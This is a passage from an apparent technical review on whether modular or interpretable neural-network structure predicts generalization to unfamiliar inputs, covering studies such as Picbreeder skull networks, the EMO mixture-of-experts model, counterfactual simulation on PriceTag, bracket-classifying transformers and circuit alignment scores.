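Whether neurons are easy to interpret is a different question from whether a network has modules. A neuron that always responds to boats could contribute to language, physics and social reasoning. In the tanh networks, two tasks were separable even though the neurons weren't specialized.

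### Which of these studies tested unfamiliar inputs

None of them tested whether a model with more specialized neurons or subspaces gives better answers on unfamiliar inputs. Han and colleagues kept only the pairs of prompts that a model answered correctly, so their lists show which neurons matter when it succeeds. They came closest with a task that applied the familiar rule for English plurals to invented words. The model had to continue a text about two "utmesitions" with the singular "utmesition".

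Saha and colleagues tested their recurrent networks on new trials of the tasks they had been trained on. They also tested subspaces in image classifiers on unusual pictures, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. One subspace mostly grouped these pictures by shape, while the other captured texture. That suggests the subspaces remain meaningful on unusual pictures, but the researchers didn't measure how the classifiers labelled the pictures.

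Tigges and colleagues used their descriptions of neurons to write new text, which activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. The descriptions therefore hold beyond the strongest activations in ordinary text. However, this tests only single neurons, and a model's answer depends on the combined effect of many neurons.

A direction's meaning may also change when activity is unusual. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it is added. Hewitt designed the vector to do this, so the result doesn't show how often the problem arises naturally. But if an unfamiliar input produces unusually strong activity along some direction, the effect could differ from the one researchers measured on ordinary text.

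## Whether more modular networks generalize better

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that networks with cleaner internal parts might handle unfamiliar inputs better. If so, developers would have a good reason to build or train networks that way. The paper's main evidence is a comparison of two small networks that draw the same skull but are organized very differently inside.

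### Two networks that draw the same skull

Each network generates a single picture. It takes a pixel's two coordinates and its distance from the centre as inputs and outputs that pixel's colour, so running it on every pixel produces the whole picture. Recording one neuron's activity on every pixel also produces a picture, which shows everything that neuron does.

One of the networks comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents, and an evolutionary algorithm altered the parents' networks to make the next generation. The site set no target, so visitors followed whatever looked interesting. Kumar and colleagues then started a network with the same layers from random weights and trained it by gradient descent, the usual method, until it reproduced the skull.

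In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the neurons' patterns are irregular, and the two halves match only in the final output. Changing one weight at a time shows the difference most clearly. One weight in the Picbreeder network controls how wide the mouth opens, and another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorts the picture in ways with no obvious meaning and almost always breaks the symmetry. The researchers picked examples that showed each network at its best, but they also published the results for all the weights.

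They call the trained network's organization a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means the network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, such as a separate one for each half of a symmetrical face. "Entangled" means things that should vary independently affect each other, as when changing a person's hair colour in an image generator also changes the plants in the background. A network can have separate modules and still be fractured, like the recurrent network that learned addition twice, once for each pair of numbers.

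### What the skulls leave open

According to the fractured entangled representation hypothesis, training a network towards a fixed objective tends to produce fractured and entangled representations, which may harm generalization most where training data are sparse. For example, if a network has separate mechanisms for counting bricks and counting apples, both may fail on an unfamiliar kind of object, whereas a single counting mechanism could still apply.

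The skull experiments don't directly test whether more modular networks generalize better. Training covered every pixel, and both networks give the right colours. The experiments changed the networks' weights rather than their inputs, so the results are better evidence of how easily a network could learn to draw a different skull than of how it handles unfamiliar inputs.

The comparison also favours Picbreeder. Its visitors had selected symmetrical patterns long before anyone saw a skull, whereas the trained network had to copy a picture whose regularities came from the Picbreeder network. Gradient descent may not be the main cause of the difference. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the evolutionary algorithm had to reproduce Picbreeder images without human selection, and it produced much more bloated networks than the originals. They also considered whether the trained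 network would look orderly along other directions, like the recurrent networks whose tasks were separable only after a change of coordinates, but it still looked disordered.

For large models, the evidence is mostly indirect. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts, but answered 10 every time for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. GPT-4 got such sums right. In 2025, an OpenAI image generator could add an extra thumb to a man's hand but not to an ape's. Kumar and colleagues interpret these failures as signs of separate mechanisms for the same concept. But a single mechanism that some contexts activate less reliably would produce the same errors. When researchers compared arithmetic in symbols, word problems and code, they found a shared core of neurons even though accuracy varied widely. Othello-GPT's rules for particular squares are better evidence of such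 fracture, because researchers found them inside the network.

Gradient descent can also produce a general method, as it did in the networks that learned modular addition. Kumar and colleagues accept that more data might unify fractured mechanisms, but doubt this would help at the frontiers of knowledge, where data is scarce.

### Training for more regular structure

Two 2026 studies tried to make gradient descent produce more orderly networks. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) repeatedly removed neurons whose activity closely matched that of another neuron in the same layer, retraining the network after each round. This reduced one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and made its features more symmetrical. They then changed each remaining weight slightly and used a vision-language model to check whether the network's picture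 still showed a skull. The network's score is the share of non-zero weights for which it did.

Three standard methods of shrinking a network to the same size scored 0 on pictures of a skull, a butterfly and an apple. The new method scored above 0 on all three, but its score peaked at a particular number of layers for each picture and fell quickly with more or fewer layers. This suggests that which connections remain matters more than how many remain. The score is a rough measure, though, because a weight with almost no effect on the picture would also pass.

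Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, used a second network to encourage regularity during training. This second network, an autoencoder, compresses the main network's activity into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct it. The main network is trained to minimize

task error + λ × reconstruction error,

where λ sets the strength of the pressure. Irregular activity is harder to compress, so the main network has an incentive to avoid it. On the butterfly picture, this produced more symmetrical neurons, though not with every random seed.

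The researchers also tested the method on division modulo 97, with half of the 9,312 problems held out. With weight decay alone, the median network took 98,000 training steps to reach 99% accuracy on the held-out problems. The four versions of the new method took between 8,000 and 48,000 steps. Some of the benefit may come from compression itself, because an autoencoder with fixed random weights also made training two to three times faster in two of the four setups.

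This is the best evidence so far that pressure towards regular activity helps a network learn a general solution. However, the ordinary networks also learned one, though later, and the held-out problems were only new combinations of familiar numbers, so the experiment doesn't show that the more regular networks would do better on harder tests.

### Modules from changing goals and sparse wiring

Modularity can also arise from the sequence of tasks a network faces. In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*, Kashtan and Alon (2005) evolved simple logic circuits and small neural networks. One goal for the circuits was

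(x XOR y) AND (z XOR w),

where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. When the goal stayed fixed, evolution usually found circuits without clear modules. When it alternated between this goal and the same formula with OR instead of AND, the circuits developed separate parts for the two XORs. They could then adapt quickly after each switch, because only the final step had to change. That is an advantage in adapting to new goals through further evolution, which is different from handling an unfamiliar input without any further changes.

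Separating the wiring by hand is less effective, as the first section's experiment with two digit-reading modules showed. In an earlier version of that experiment, with 100 neurons per module, Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, measured specialization in three ways. They retrained a small readout to see which digit a module could identify, looked for the weights needed to identify each digit, and checked how much a module's activity depended on each digit. By the first and third measures, specialization began to rise only when fewer than 1% of the possible connections between the modules (100 of 10,000 in each direction) were active. The measure based on weights rose earlier, but only slightly until the share fell below about 11%.

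### New combinations of familiar parts

Modules should help most when the task itself has separate parts. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) reports a clean case, in which networks had to learn functions of the form

f(x₁, x₂) = χ[ψ₁(x₁) + ψ₂(x₂)].

In the target formula, each input goes through its own function, ψ₁ or ψ₂, and a third function, χ, acts on the sum. A network with a separate channel for each input generalized far outside its training data. When the target was a bell-shaped Gaussian function, the two channels correctly learned quadratic functions. The network's wiring matched the formula exactly, which gave it a large hint about the solution. The same wiring would be a handicap if the effect of x₁ depended on x₂ in a more complicated way.

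D'Amario, Sasaki and Boix (2021), in *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?*, varied the modularity of networks that answer questions about images. To answer "Is the green object left of the 2?", such a network uses one module to find the green object, one to find the 2 and one to compare their positions. The researchers gave each network the correct sequence of steps, so it didn't have to work out which modules to use.

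The images showed handwritten digits in five colours, three sizes and three levels of brightness, for a total of 450 combinations. The networks trained on some of the combinations and faced others in the test. The researchers compared three designs:

- one module shared by all jobs
- one module for each group of related jobs, such as recognizing colours
- one module for each single job, such as recognizing green

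The middle option worked best, especially in the first stage of the network, which processes the image. Sharing one module for everything worked worst, with some gaps of about 15 percentage points. A plausible reason is that a module for all colours can reuse what it learns about green when it processes red, but is less likely to learn which digits happened to be green in training.

Even the best design needed varied training data. All the networks were close to 100% accurate on familiar combinations, but accuracy on new ones could be very low when the training data included only a few combinations. Ten times as many images of the same combinations didn't help.

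Modularity also had a drawback on CLEVR-CoGenT, a harder test with three-dimensional scenes. In training, cubes come in one set of colours and cylinders in another, and the test swaps the two sets. Giving each group of jobs its own image module raised accuracy on the new combinations from 73.2% to 77.3%, but lowered it on familiar ones from 98.0% to 94.4%. On the new combinations, accuracy rose from 40% to 52% for questions about an object's shape, but fell from 89% to 79% for questions about whether two objects have the same shape.

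In *Improving Systematic Generalization Through Modularity and Augmentation*, Ruis and Lake (2022) combined separate modules for processes such as perception and navigation with extra training examples. This raised the share of exactly correct answers by 70% and 40% over earlier methods on two tests from gSCAN, a benchmark in which a network follows commands in a simulated grid world. They still describe systematic generalization as very difficult, even on an artificial benchmark.

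### Having modules and using them well

In all these experiments, people decided how to divide the work. Training often fails to find a good division by itself, as Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022) showed in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*. They trained about 20,000 models on artificial tasks with 2 to 32 rules. In the simplest tasks, each rule c combined two numbers with its own weights:

y = α_c x₁ + β_c x₂.

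The input included a label for the rule. A modular network had as many modules as there were rules, and its output was a weighted sum of the modules' outputs. The researchers compared four systems:

| System | How it divides the work |
|---|---|
| Monolithic | One large network handles every rule |
| Modular | The network learns to choose modules from the whole input |
| Modular, label only | The network learns to choose modules from the rule's label |
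| Perfectly specialized | The researchers assign one module to each rule |

The perfectly specialized system won most of the comparisons, and its advantage was greatest when there were many rules. The ordinary modular system beat the monolithic one only slightly. Some of its modules were hardly ever active, while others handled several rules, and this got worse as the number of rules increased. Choosing modules from the label alone helped but didn't solve the problem.

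These results also held on unfamiliar inputs, but Mittal and colleagues tested only two kinds: numbers drawn from a wider range and sequences of a different length. The experiment is good evidence that specialization can help and that training often fails to produce it, but it doesn't show whether specialized modules can handle new combinations.

### What the training data must cover

Schug and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering modular solutions that generalize compositionally*, examined when training can find modules that recombine correctly. Their networks learned from a teacher network that mixed a fixed set of modules differently for each task. The paper proves that a network can recover the modules without training on every combination, but the training tasks must include every module and link them all. Suppose module A appears only with B, and C only with D. A network could learn both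 pairs perfectly and still fail on A with C, because nothing in training forces the two pairs to use compatible internal formats. Adding tasks that combine B with C would link them.

*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) applies a similar idea to reasoning in language models. It separates whether training can recover reusable skills from whether those skills work together in new combinations. Its theory gives sufficient conditions for recovering the skills. If those conditions don't hold, a model may instead learn whole patterns of reasoning tied to the contexts in which they appeared.

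Parts that interact are harder to recombine. What morning light indicates about the time, for example, depends on the season. Schwarcz (2026), in *Factorization Regret Mediates Compositional Generalization in Latent Space*, measures how much such interactions matter by comparing two ideal observers, one that takes them into account and one that treats each hidden variable separately. Factorization regret is the KL divergence between their beliefs about the variable they need to infer:

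D_KL(belief with interactions ‖ belief without them).

Ignoring interactions between variables makes no difference when only one variable matters. In the experiments, recurrent networks whose internal connections stayed random did no better than the observer that ignores interactions, and they sometimes became more confident in a wrong answer as evidence accumulated. Fully trained networks matched the observer that accounts for interactions. Keeping variables separate can therefore cause errors when a network needs to combine them.

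Schwarcz then tested new combinations of variables. The network had to learn how the variables interact, and 10% of the variables were test variables. Each training example contained at most one test variable, and never as the variable to infer. The final test used only combinations of test variables. The network generalized to these combinations only when the total number of variables was large enough. With too few, it learned the training variables but couldn't transfer this to the test combinations. The network was always told which variables were relevant, which a real-world system would often have to work out.

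### EMO, a language model with separable experts

Many large language models already have a form of modularity. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. But in ordinary mixture-of-experts models, the experts tend to specialize in things like prepositions or punctuation, so almost any text needs most of them.

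Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, trained a model whose experts form groups by subject. It has 14 billion weights, of which about 1 billion are active for any token, and it learned from 1 trillion tokens. Each layer has 128 experts, one of which is always active. The researchers didn't label any subjects. They assumed that a document is usually about one subject, and restricted the router as follows:

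1. For each document, average the router's scores for every expert over all the tokens.
2. Keep the experts with the highest averages as the document's pool.
3. Let each token use only experts from that pool.

The researchers varied the size of the pool at random between documents so that the model would work with groups of different sizes. They also had to keep all the experts in use during training. The usual method balances their use within a few documents at a time, which would have pushed each document's tokens towards many experts, so the researchers balanced it across a much larger set of documents.

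The resulting groups correspond to subjects such as health, US politics and film reviews. To test a single subject, the researchers kept only the experts that the router favoured on a few examples. With 32 of the 128 experts, EMO's accuracy fell by about 1 percentage point, and with 16 it fell by about 3. A standard model with the same architecture and training data lost about 10 and 15 points respectively. Both full models scored about 42% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test where guessing scores 25%, so a loss of 15 points would leave the standard model little better than guessing. A more sophisticated way of choosing experts didn't solve the standard model's problem, so the difference comes mainly from training.

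These results show that EMO's groups can work largely on their own, but not that the model generalizes better. The full model scored within 2 points of the standard one on all five sets of benchmarks, and slightly below it on four. The tests with fewer experts measured how much ability the model keeps when most experts are missing. They used school and university subjects that are common in training text, such as maths and history, so they didn't measure how the model handles unfamiliar inputs.

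Grouping experts by subject could even make fracture worse. If the experts for medicine and those for physics each learn their own way to work with percentages, the model is modular but has two mechanisms for one concept. Kumar and colleagues raise this possibility for mixture-of-experts models in general, though EMO's always-active expert might hold some of the shared skills. Some evidence suggests that groups can still work together after they change. When Wang and colleagues trained a group of 32 experts further and put it back into the full model, that model improved, but it didn't do as well as the group on its own. A more direct test of generalization would use questions that combine subjects rarely found in the same document, because the experts for those subjects would have had little training together.

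## Predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs from internal structure

Most of the researchers in the previous sections saw a network fail, as with the taxi network's illegal turns, and then looked inside for the cause. A harder test of understanding is to examine a network on familiar inputs and predict how it will handle unfamiliar ones. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that claims about a network's mechanisms should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive in this sense.

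A model that translates English into Spanish has to choose a gender for "the doctor". If every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, a neuron that makes masculine words more likely could be responding to doctors or to men, and it is impossible to tell which from the training examples. The two descriptions lead to different predictions about a female doctor.

Some predictions are also more specific than others. For the network that added numbers with two heuristics, a researcher might predict only that it will get 147 + 238 wrong, or that it will answer 195. The first kind of prediction is enough to decide when to distrust a network, but the second is needed to know what it will do.

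### Checking whether a known mechanism is at work

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict whether a language model's answer is correct. They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks. In one, PriceTag, the model has to say whether an item's price lies between two limits, such as $5 and $12 for a $9 item.

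Earlier work had identified a mechanism for this task. Its causal variables are intermediate results that influence the answer. One might be whether the price is above the lower limit. To locate this variable, a program searches the residual stream for directions along which copying values from one prompt to another changes the answer as the mechanism predicts.

The unfamiliar prompts use a different currency. Suppose the model answers "no" when asked whether a 3-lira item costs between 5 and 12 lira. The first method, counterfactual simulation, tests this answer as follows:

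1. Run the model on the lira prompt and save the part of its internal state that holds the variable.
2. Choose a familiar prompt that the model answers correctly, such as the one about the $9 item, where the answer is "yes".
3. Copy the saved part into the run on the familiar prompt. If it carries the information "below the lower limit", the answer should change to "no".
4. Repeat with other familiar prompts. The score is the share of them on which the model gives the answer that the mechanism predicts.

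A low score suggests that the model reached its answer to the lira prompt in some other way, so the answer is more likely to be wrong. But a high score doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because the researchers can infer the variable's expected value from the model's own answer. A model that clearly but wrongly represents 3 as more than 5 could still score well.

The second method, value probing, takes less compute. It trains a linear probe to read the variable's value on familiar prompts, then uses the probe's confidence on a new prompt as the prediction. The probe's confidence is low when the internal state is halfway between two values, but it can be very high for a state far outside the probe's training range, so the probe may miss some unusual states.

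The table shows how well each method separated correct answers from wrong ones on PriceTag, measured by AUC. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Familiar prompts | Different currency |
|---|---|---|
| The model's confidence in its output | 0.793 | 0.631 |
| Probe for correctness, last position in the prompt | 0.955 | 0.627 |
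| Probe for correctness, causal variables | 0.955 | 0.693 |
| Value probing | 0.888 | 0.777 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 | 0.856 |

The probes trained directly on right and wrong answers did best on familiar prompts but lost most of their advantage when the currency changed. Scores on familiar prompts were therefore a poor guide to choosing a method for unfamiliar ones.

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of ten such changes to the five tasks. But its success on PriceTag depended on a rule for extracting the answer from the model's text. A simpler version that compared the first few output tokens scored only 0.624 with the new currency. The method also needs a well-understood mechanism. On familiar questions from MMLU, which cover many subjects and share little except their multiple-choice format, it did slightly worse than the model's own confidence.

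Huang and colleagues found variables in early layers that strongly influenced the model's answer but predicted its errors poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it goes wrong later. The unfamiliar prompts mostly changed details that don't affect how a problem is solved, such as spelling, wording or language, so the experiments don't show whether the approach would work when a mechanism has to extend to much larger numbers.

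### Which rule a model has learned

Copies of BERT with almost the same score on ordinary tests could differ widely in how they handled sentences designed to defeat the word-overlap shortcut. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, investigated whether researchers can detect such differences in advance. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid, using data that fit two rules:

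- **Counting:** the string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets.
- **Nesting:** the numbers are equal, and no point in the string has more closing than opening brackets before it or at it.

The string "(())" satisfies both the counting rule and the nesting rule, and "(()" satisfies neither. The training data contained only strings of these two types. The test strings were like "())(", which satisfies the counting rule but breaks the nesting rule at the third bracket.

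All the models were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings. On the test strings, most followed one of the two rules fairly consistently. A small third group classified a string as valid if it began with an opening bracket. These models can't have relied on that heuristic for familiar strings, because it gets half the invalid ones wrong. Li and colleagues suggest that it was left over from early training and that the models suppressed it only on familiar inputs.

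The researchers then looked for attention heads that tracked the nesting rule on familiar strings. These heads give either more or less attention to positions that break the rule than to all other positions. Models with at least one such head usually followed the nesting rule on the test strings. Models with only one layer had no such heads and never learned the rule.

To see whether the heads caused this behaviour, the researchers made every head spread its attention evenly. The result depended on the type of head:

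- Violation-detecting heads always attend more to the positions that break the rule. In models with these heads, the change made the models follow the nesting rule less often.
- Sign-matching heads attend to those positions only if the rule is also broken at the end of the string, and otherwise attend to the rest. In models with these heads, the change made the models follow the nesting rule more often.

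The second type was much more common. The attention pattern in these heads was therefore a sign that a model would follow the nesting rule, even though the pattern made the model follow the rule less reliably. A plausible explanation is that a head can track violations only if the model has computed where they are, and other components can use that information to apply the rule.

The same intervention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average. A researcher who tested the heads only on those strings would have concluded that their attention hardly mattered.

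Li and colleagues found a similar sign in 79 language models trained to turn statements into questions. In the training data, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front gave the same result as moving the main clause's auxiliary. The two rules give different results for "My dogs that do wait don't move the unicorn": moving the main auxiliary gives "Don't my dogs that do wait move the unicorn?", while moving the first one gives "Do my dogs that wait don't move the unicorn?" Models with an attention head that attended strongly to the main auxiliary on familiar sentences tended to follow the main-clause rule on unfamiliar ones. Ablating the heads barely changed these models' behaviour, so there was no sign of suppression.

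These results need not conflict with the PriceTag experiment, where causal variables gave the best predictions, because that experiment compared different prompts in one model, while the bracket experiment compared different models. Across a population of models, a feature can reliably indicate a rule without helping to carry it out, just as a symptom can reliably indicate a disease without causing it.

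To use this method, researchers need a population of models in which to establish the link between internal structure and behaviour. Attention patterns predicted the rules of models left out of the analysis, but those models came from the same population. Developers of a large language model don't have hundreds of copies to compare, and they rarely know in advance that it must have learned one of two rules.

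### Comparing circuits across kinds of image

In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) ranked image classifiers by how well they should handle an unfamiliar style of image. Their main dataset, PACS, contains seven classes, including dogs and horses, in four domains: photos, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. They trained models on three domains and tested them on the fourth.

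The idea is that a model which recognizes dogs with the same circuit in photos and paintings is more likely to recognize them in sketches. For each class and domain, the researchers ablated neurons one at a time, kept the most important ones, and measured how these affected each other. They then compared the resulting circuits in pairs. If Sᵢⱼ is the similarity, from 0 to 1, between the circuit for class i in one domain and the circuit for class j in another, and there are c classes, the Circuit Alignment Score is

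(1/c) Σᵢ Sᵢᵢ − (1/(c(c−1))) Σᵢ≠ⱼ Sᵢⱼ.

The first term is the average similarity for the same class, and the second is the average for different classes. Suppose the circuits for dogs in photos and paintings have a similarity of 0.8 and those for horses 0.6, while the two dog–horse similarities are 0.3 and 0.1. The score is then 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5.

The researchers tested 48 models, one for each combination of four architectures, four training methods and three ways to limit overfitting. The table shows the rank correlation between each measure and accuracy on the unfamiliar domain, where 1 means the models fall in the same order on both. Office-Home and DomainNet are larger datasets of the same kind.

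| Measure | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Alignment Score | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy on new images from the training domains | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| CKA, the best measure of activation similarity | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

Banerjee and colleagues emphasize the comparison between the circuit score and CKA. Ordinary accuracy on the training domains is a stronger baseline and much easier to measure, but the circuit score still clearly outperforms it.

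The score needs labelled images from the training domains but none from the unfamiliar domain, although the paper describes this as prediction from a model's weights alone. It also needs more than one training domain. With only one, there is nothing to compare, and the correlation fell to between 0.39 and 0.52.

The paper also contains a proof that the ranking becomes more reliable with more domains. For two models whose scores differ by m on average, with variance σ² between domains, the chance that M domains put them in the wrong order is at most

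σ² / (M m²).

With three domains and σ equal to m, this limit is one in three, which isn't a strong guarantee. It also depends on the domains being random samples from the same collection as the unfamiliar ones.

More importantly, the proof covers only the order of the models' scores. To link that order to accuracy, Banerjee and colleagues assume that a model with higher accuracy across domains always has a higher average score. They prove a related result only for models with perfect accuracy. The measured correlations suggest that the assumption is roughly true on these three datasets, but there is no proof that it holds elsewhere.

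### Does reliable generalization require an exact match?

In *Exactness at Inference* (September 2026), Rocha, Dutra and colleagues argue that a system generalizes to an unfamiliar input only if the representation it uses for that input has the same structure as the process that produced the data. A close approximation isn't enough, because training made it close only on familiar inputs.

A simple example is a network whose neurons replace negative totals with zero, so it can only produce graphs made of straight segments. When it learns x² on the range from −3 to 3, many short segments follow the curve closely. Beyond 3, the last segment continues as approximately 6x − 9, which gives 27 at x = 6 instead of 36. The same kind of network can learn |x| and extend it with almost no error, because the graph of |x| consists of two straight lines.

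The training data must also determine the right representation. A network trained on three teeth of a fifty-tooth sawtooth won't reproduce the rest, although it could represent all fifty. The bracket models had a similar problem, since their training data was consistent with both counting and nesting.

The criterion can also predict which changes in the input will cause large errors. Rocha and colleagues trained networks on a function that depends only on the distance from a central point. One design calculated this distance exactly and learned the rest from data. Its average error was 0.049 on familiar inputs and 0.046 at new angles, but 4.88 at new distances, where an ordinary design's error was 2.42. Building in the symmetry helped only with rotations, which leave the distance unchanged.

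However, several approximate procedures do extend beyond their training data:

- GraIL predicts missing links in a network of facts from the pattern of nearby links, without using the identities of the people or things involved. It works on entirely new networks, although it scores possible links with a learned approximation.
- The Sokoban planner solved simple corridors larger than any level in its training, even though its signal faded with distance.
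- On ARC-AGI, a collection of puzzles that test adaptation to new problems, systems that predict the answer directly have led the reported results on the private test set. In a comparison that Rocha and colleagues cite, such systems did better on fuzzy visual concepts, while systems that wrote and ran programs did better on precise calculations and combinations of concepts.

Rocha and colleagues reply that GraIL's success is a matter of degree and that high accuracy isn't the same as exactness. This reply defends the criterion but makes it less informative, because the criterion is close to true by definition if "generalizes" means "gives exactly the right result however far the input is from the training data". If the word means "remains useful on many unfamiliar inputs", these cases count against the criterion.

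An approximate calculation can also give exactly the right answer when the possible answers are discrete. The network that added modulo 113 only approximately followed its formula, so its scores had small errors, but its answer was still correct as long as the right number had the highest score.

The argument that errors accumulate has a similar exception. If step k of a calculation adds an error of at most εₖ, and step j multiplies any error it receives by at most Lⱼ, the final error after n steps is at most

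Σₖ εₖ × (the product of Lⱼ over all later steps).

If each of 20 steps adds an error of 0.0001, this limit is about 105 when every step doubles earlier errors and about 0.0002 when every step halves them. Approximation is therefore most dangerous in procedures that amplify small errors. A procedure that shrinks them can run for a long time even if each step is inexact.

Rocha and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion isn't a theorem. One counterexample would be a learned approximation that exactly matches a mechanism not made of straight segments, even on inputs chosen to break the approximation. None of the cases above does this. The criterion is more convincing as a warning about unlimited extrapolation than as a general condition for handling unfamiliar inputs.

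### Predicting a failure and predicting an action

The x² example also shows why it is easier to predict that a network will fail than to predict what it will output. The criterion implies that standard networks will go wrong far enough outside the training range, but how they go wrong depends on their neurons. In one experiment, a network of sigmoid neurons, whose outputs have a fixed maximum and minimum, levelled off near 20 on one side of the range and 23 on the other. A network with GELU neurons, a type common in transformers, kept growing roughly in a straight line on both sides. Other networks, especially ones with many input dimensions, drift towards a constant answer as their inputs become more unusual.

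Even failure can be difficult to predict without looking inside a network. Rocha and colleagues trained six networks on sin(x² + y²) near the centre of a plane and tested them further out. Because the function repeats, the training data determine the answer for 56.3% of the distant test points, if the learner discovers the repetition. These points were, on average, farther from the training data than the others, so distance was a misleading guide to which answers the data determined. The six networks did badly on both groups, but differed from each other by only about a quarter of their average error, so their agreement was a poor sign of accuracy.

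Counterfactual simulation can flag a suspicious answer, but it doesn't show what the model will say instead of the correct one. This hardly matters on PriceTag, where the only answers are "yes" and "no", but it matters much more when a model can write anything. The circuit score ranks whole models, but the similarities it is based on can suggest specific errors. For example, if the circuits for dogs and horses become alike across domains, the model may start to confuse the two.

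The bracket study came closest to predicting behaviour itself. Once researchers know that a model follows the counting rule, they can work out its answer to any new string, as long as the model keeps to the rule. This kind of prediction is often the one that matters for an agent, because getting stuck can have very different consequences from skilfully pursuing the wrong goal, as the maze-running mouse did. To make such a prediction about a large language model, researchers would first need a short list of rules it might have learned, and for most tasks nobody has one.
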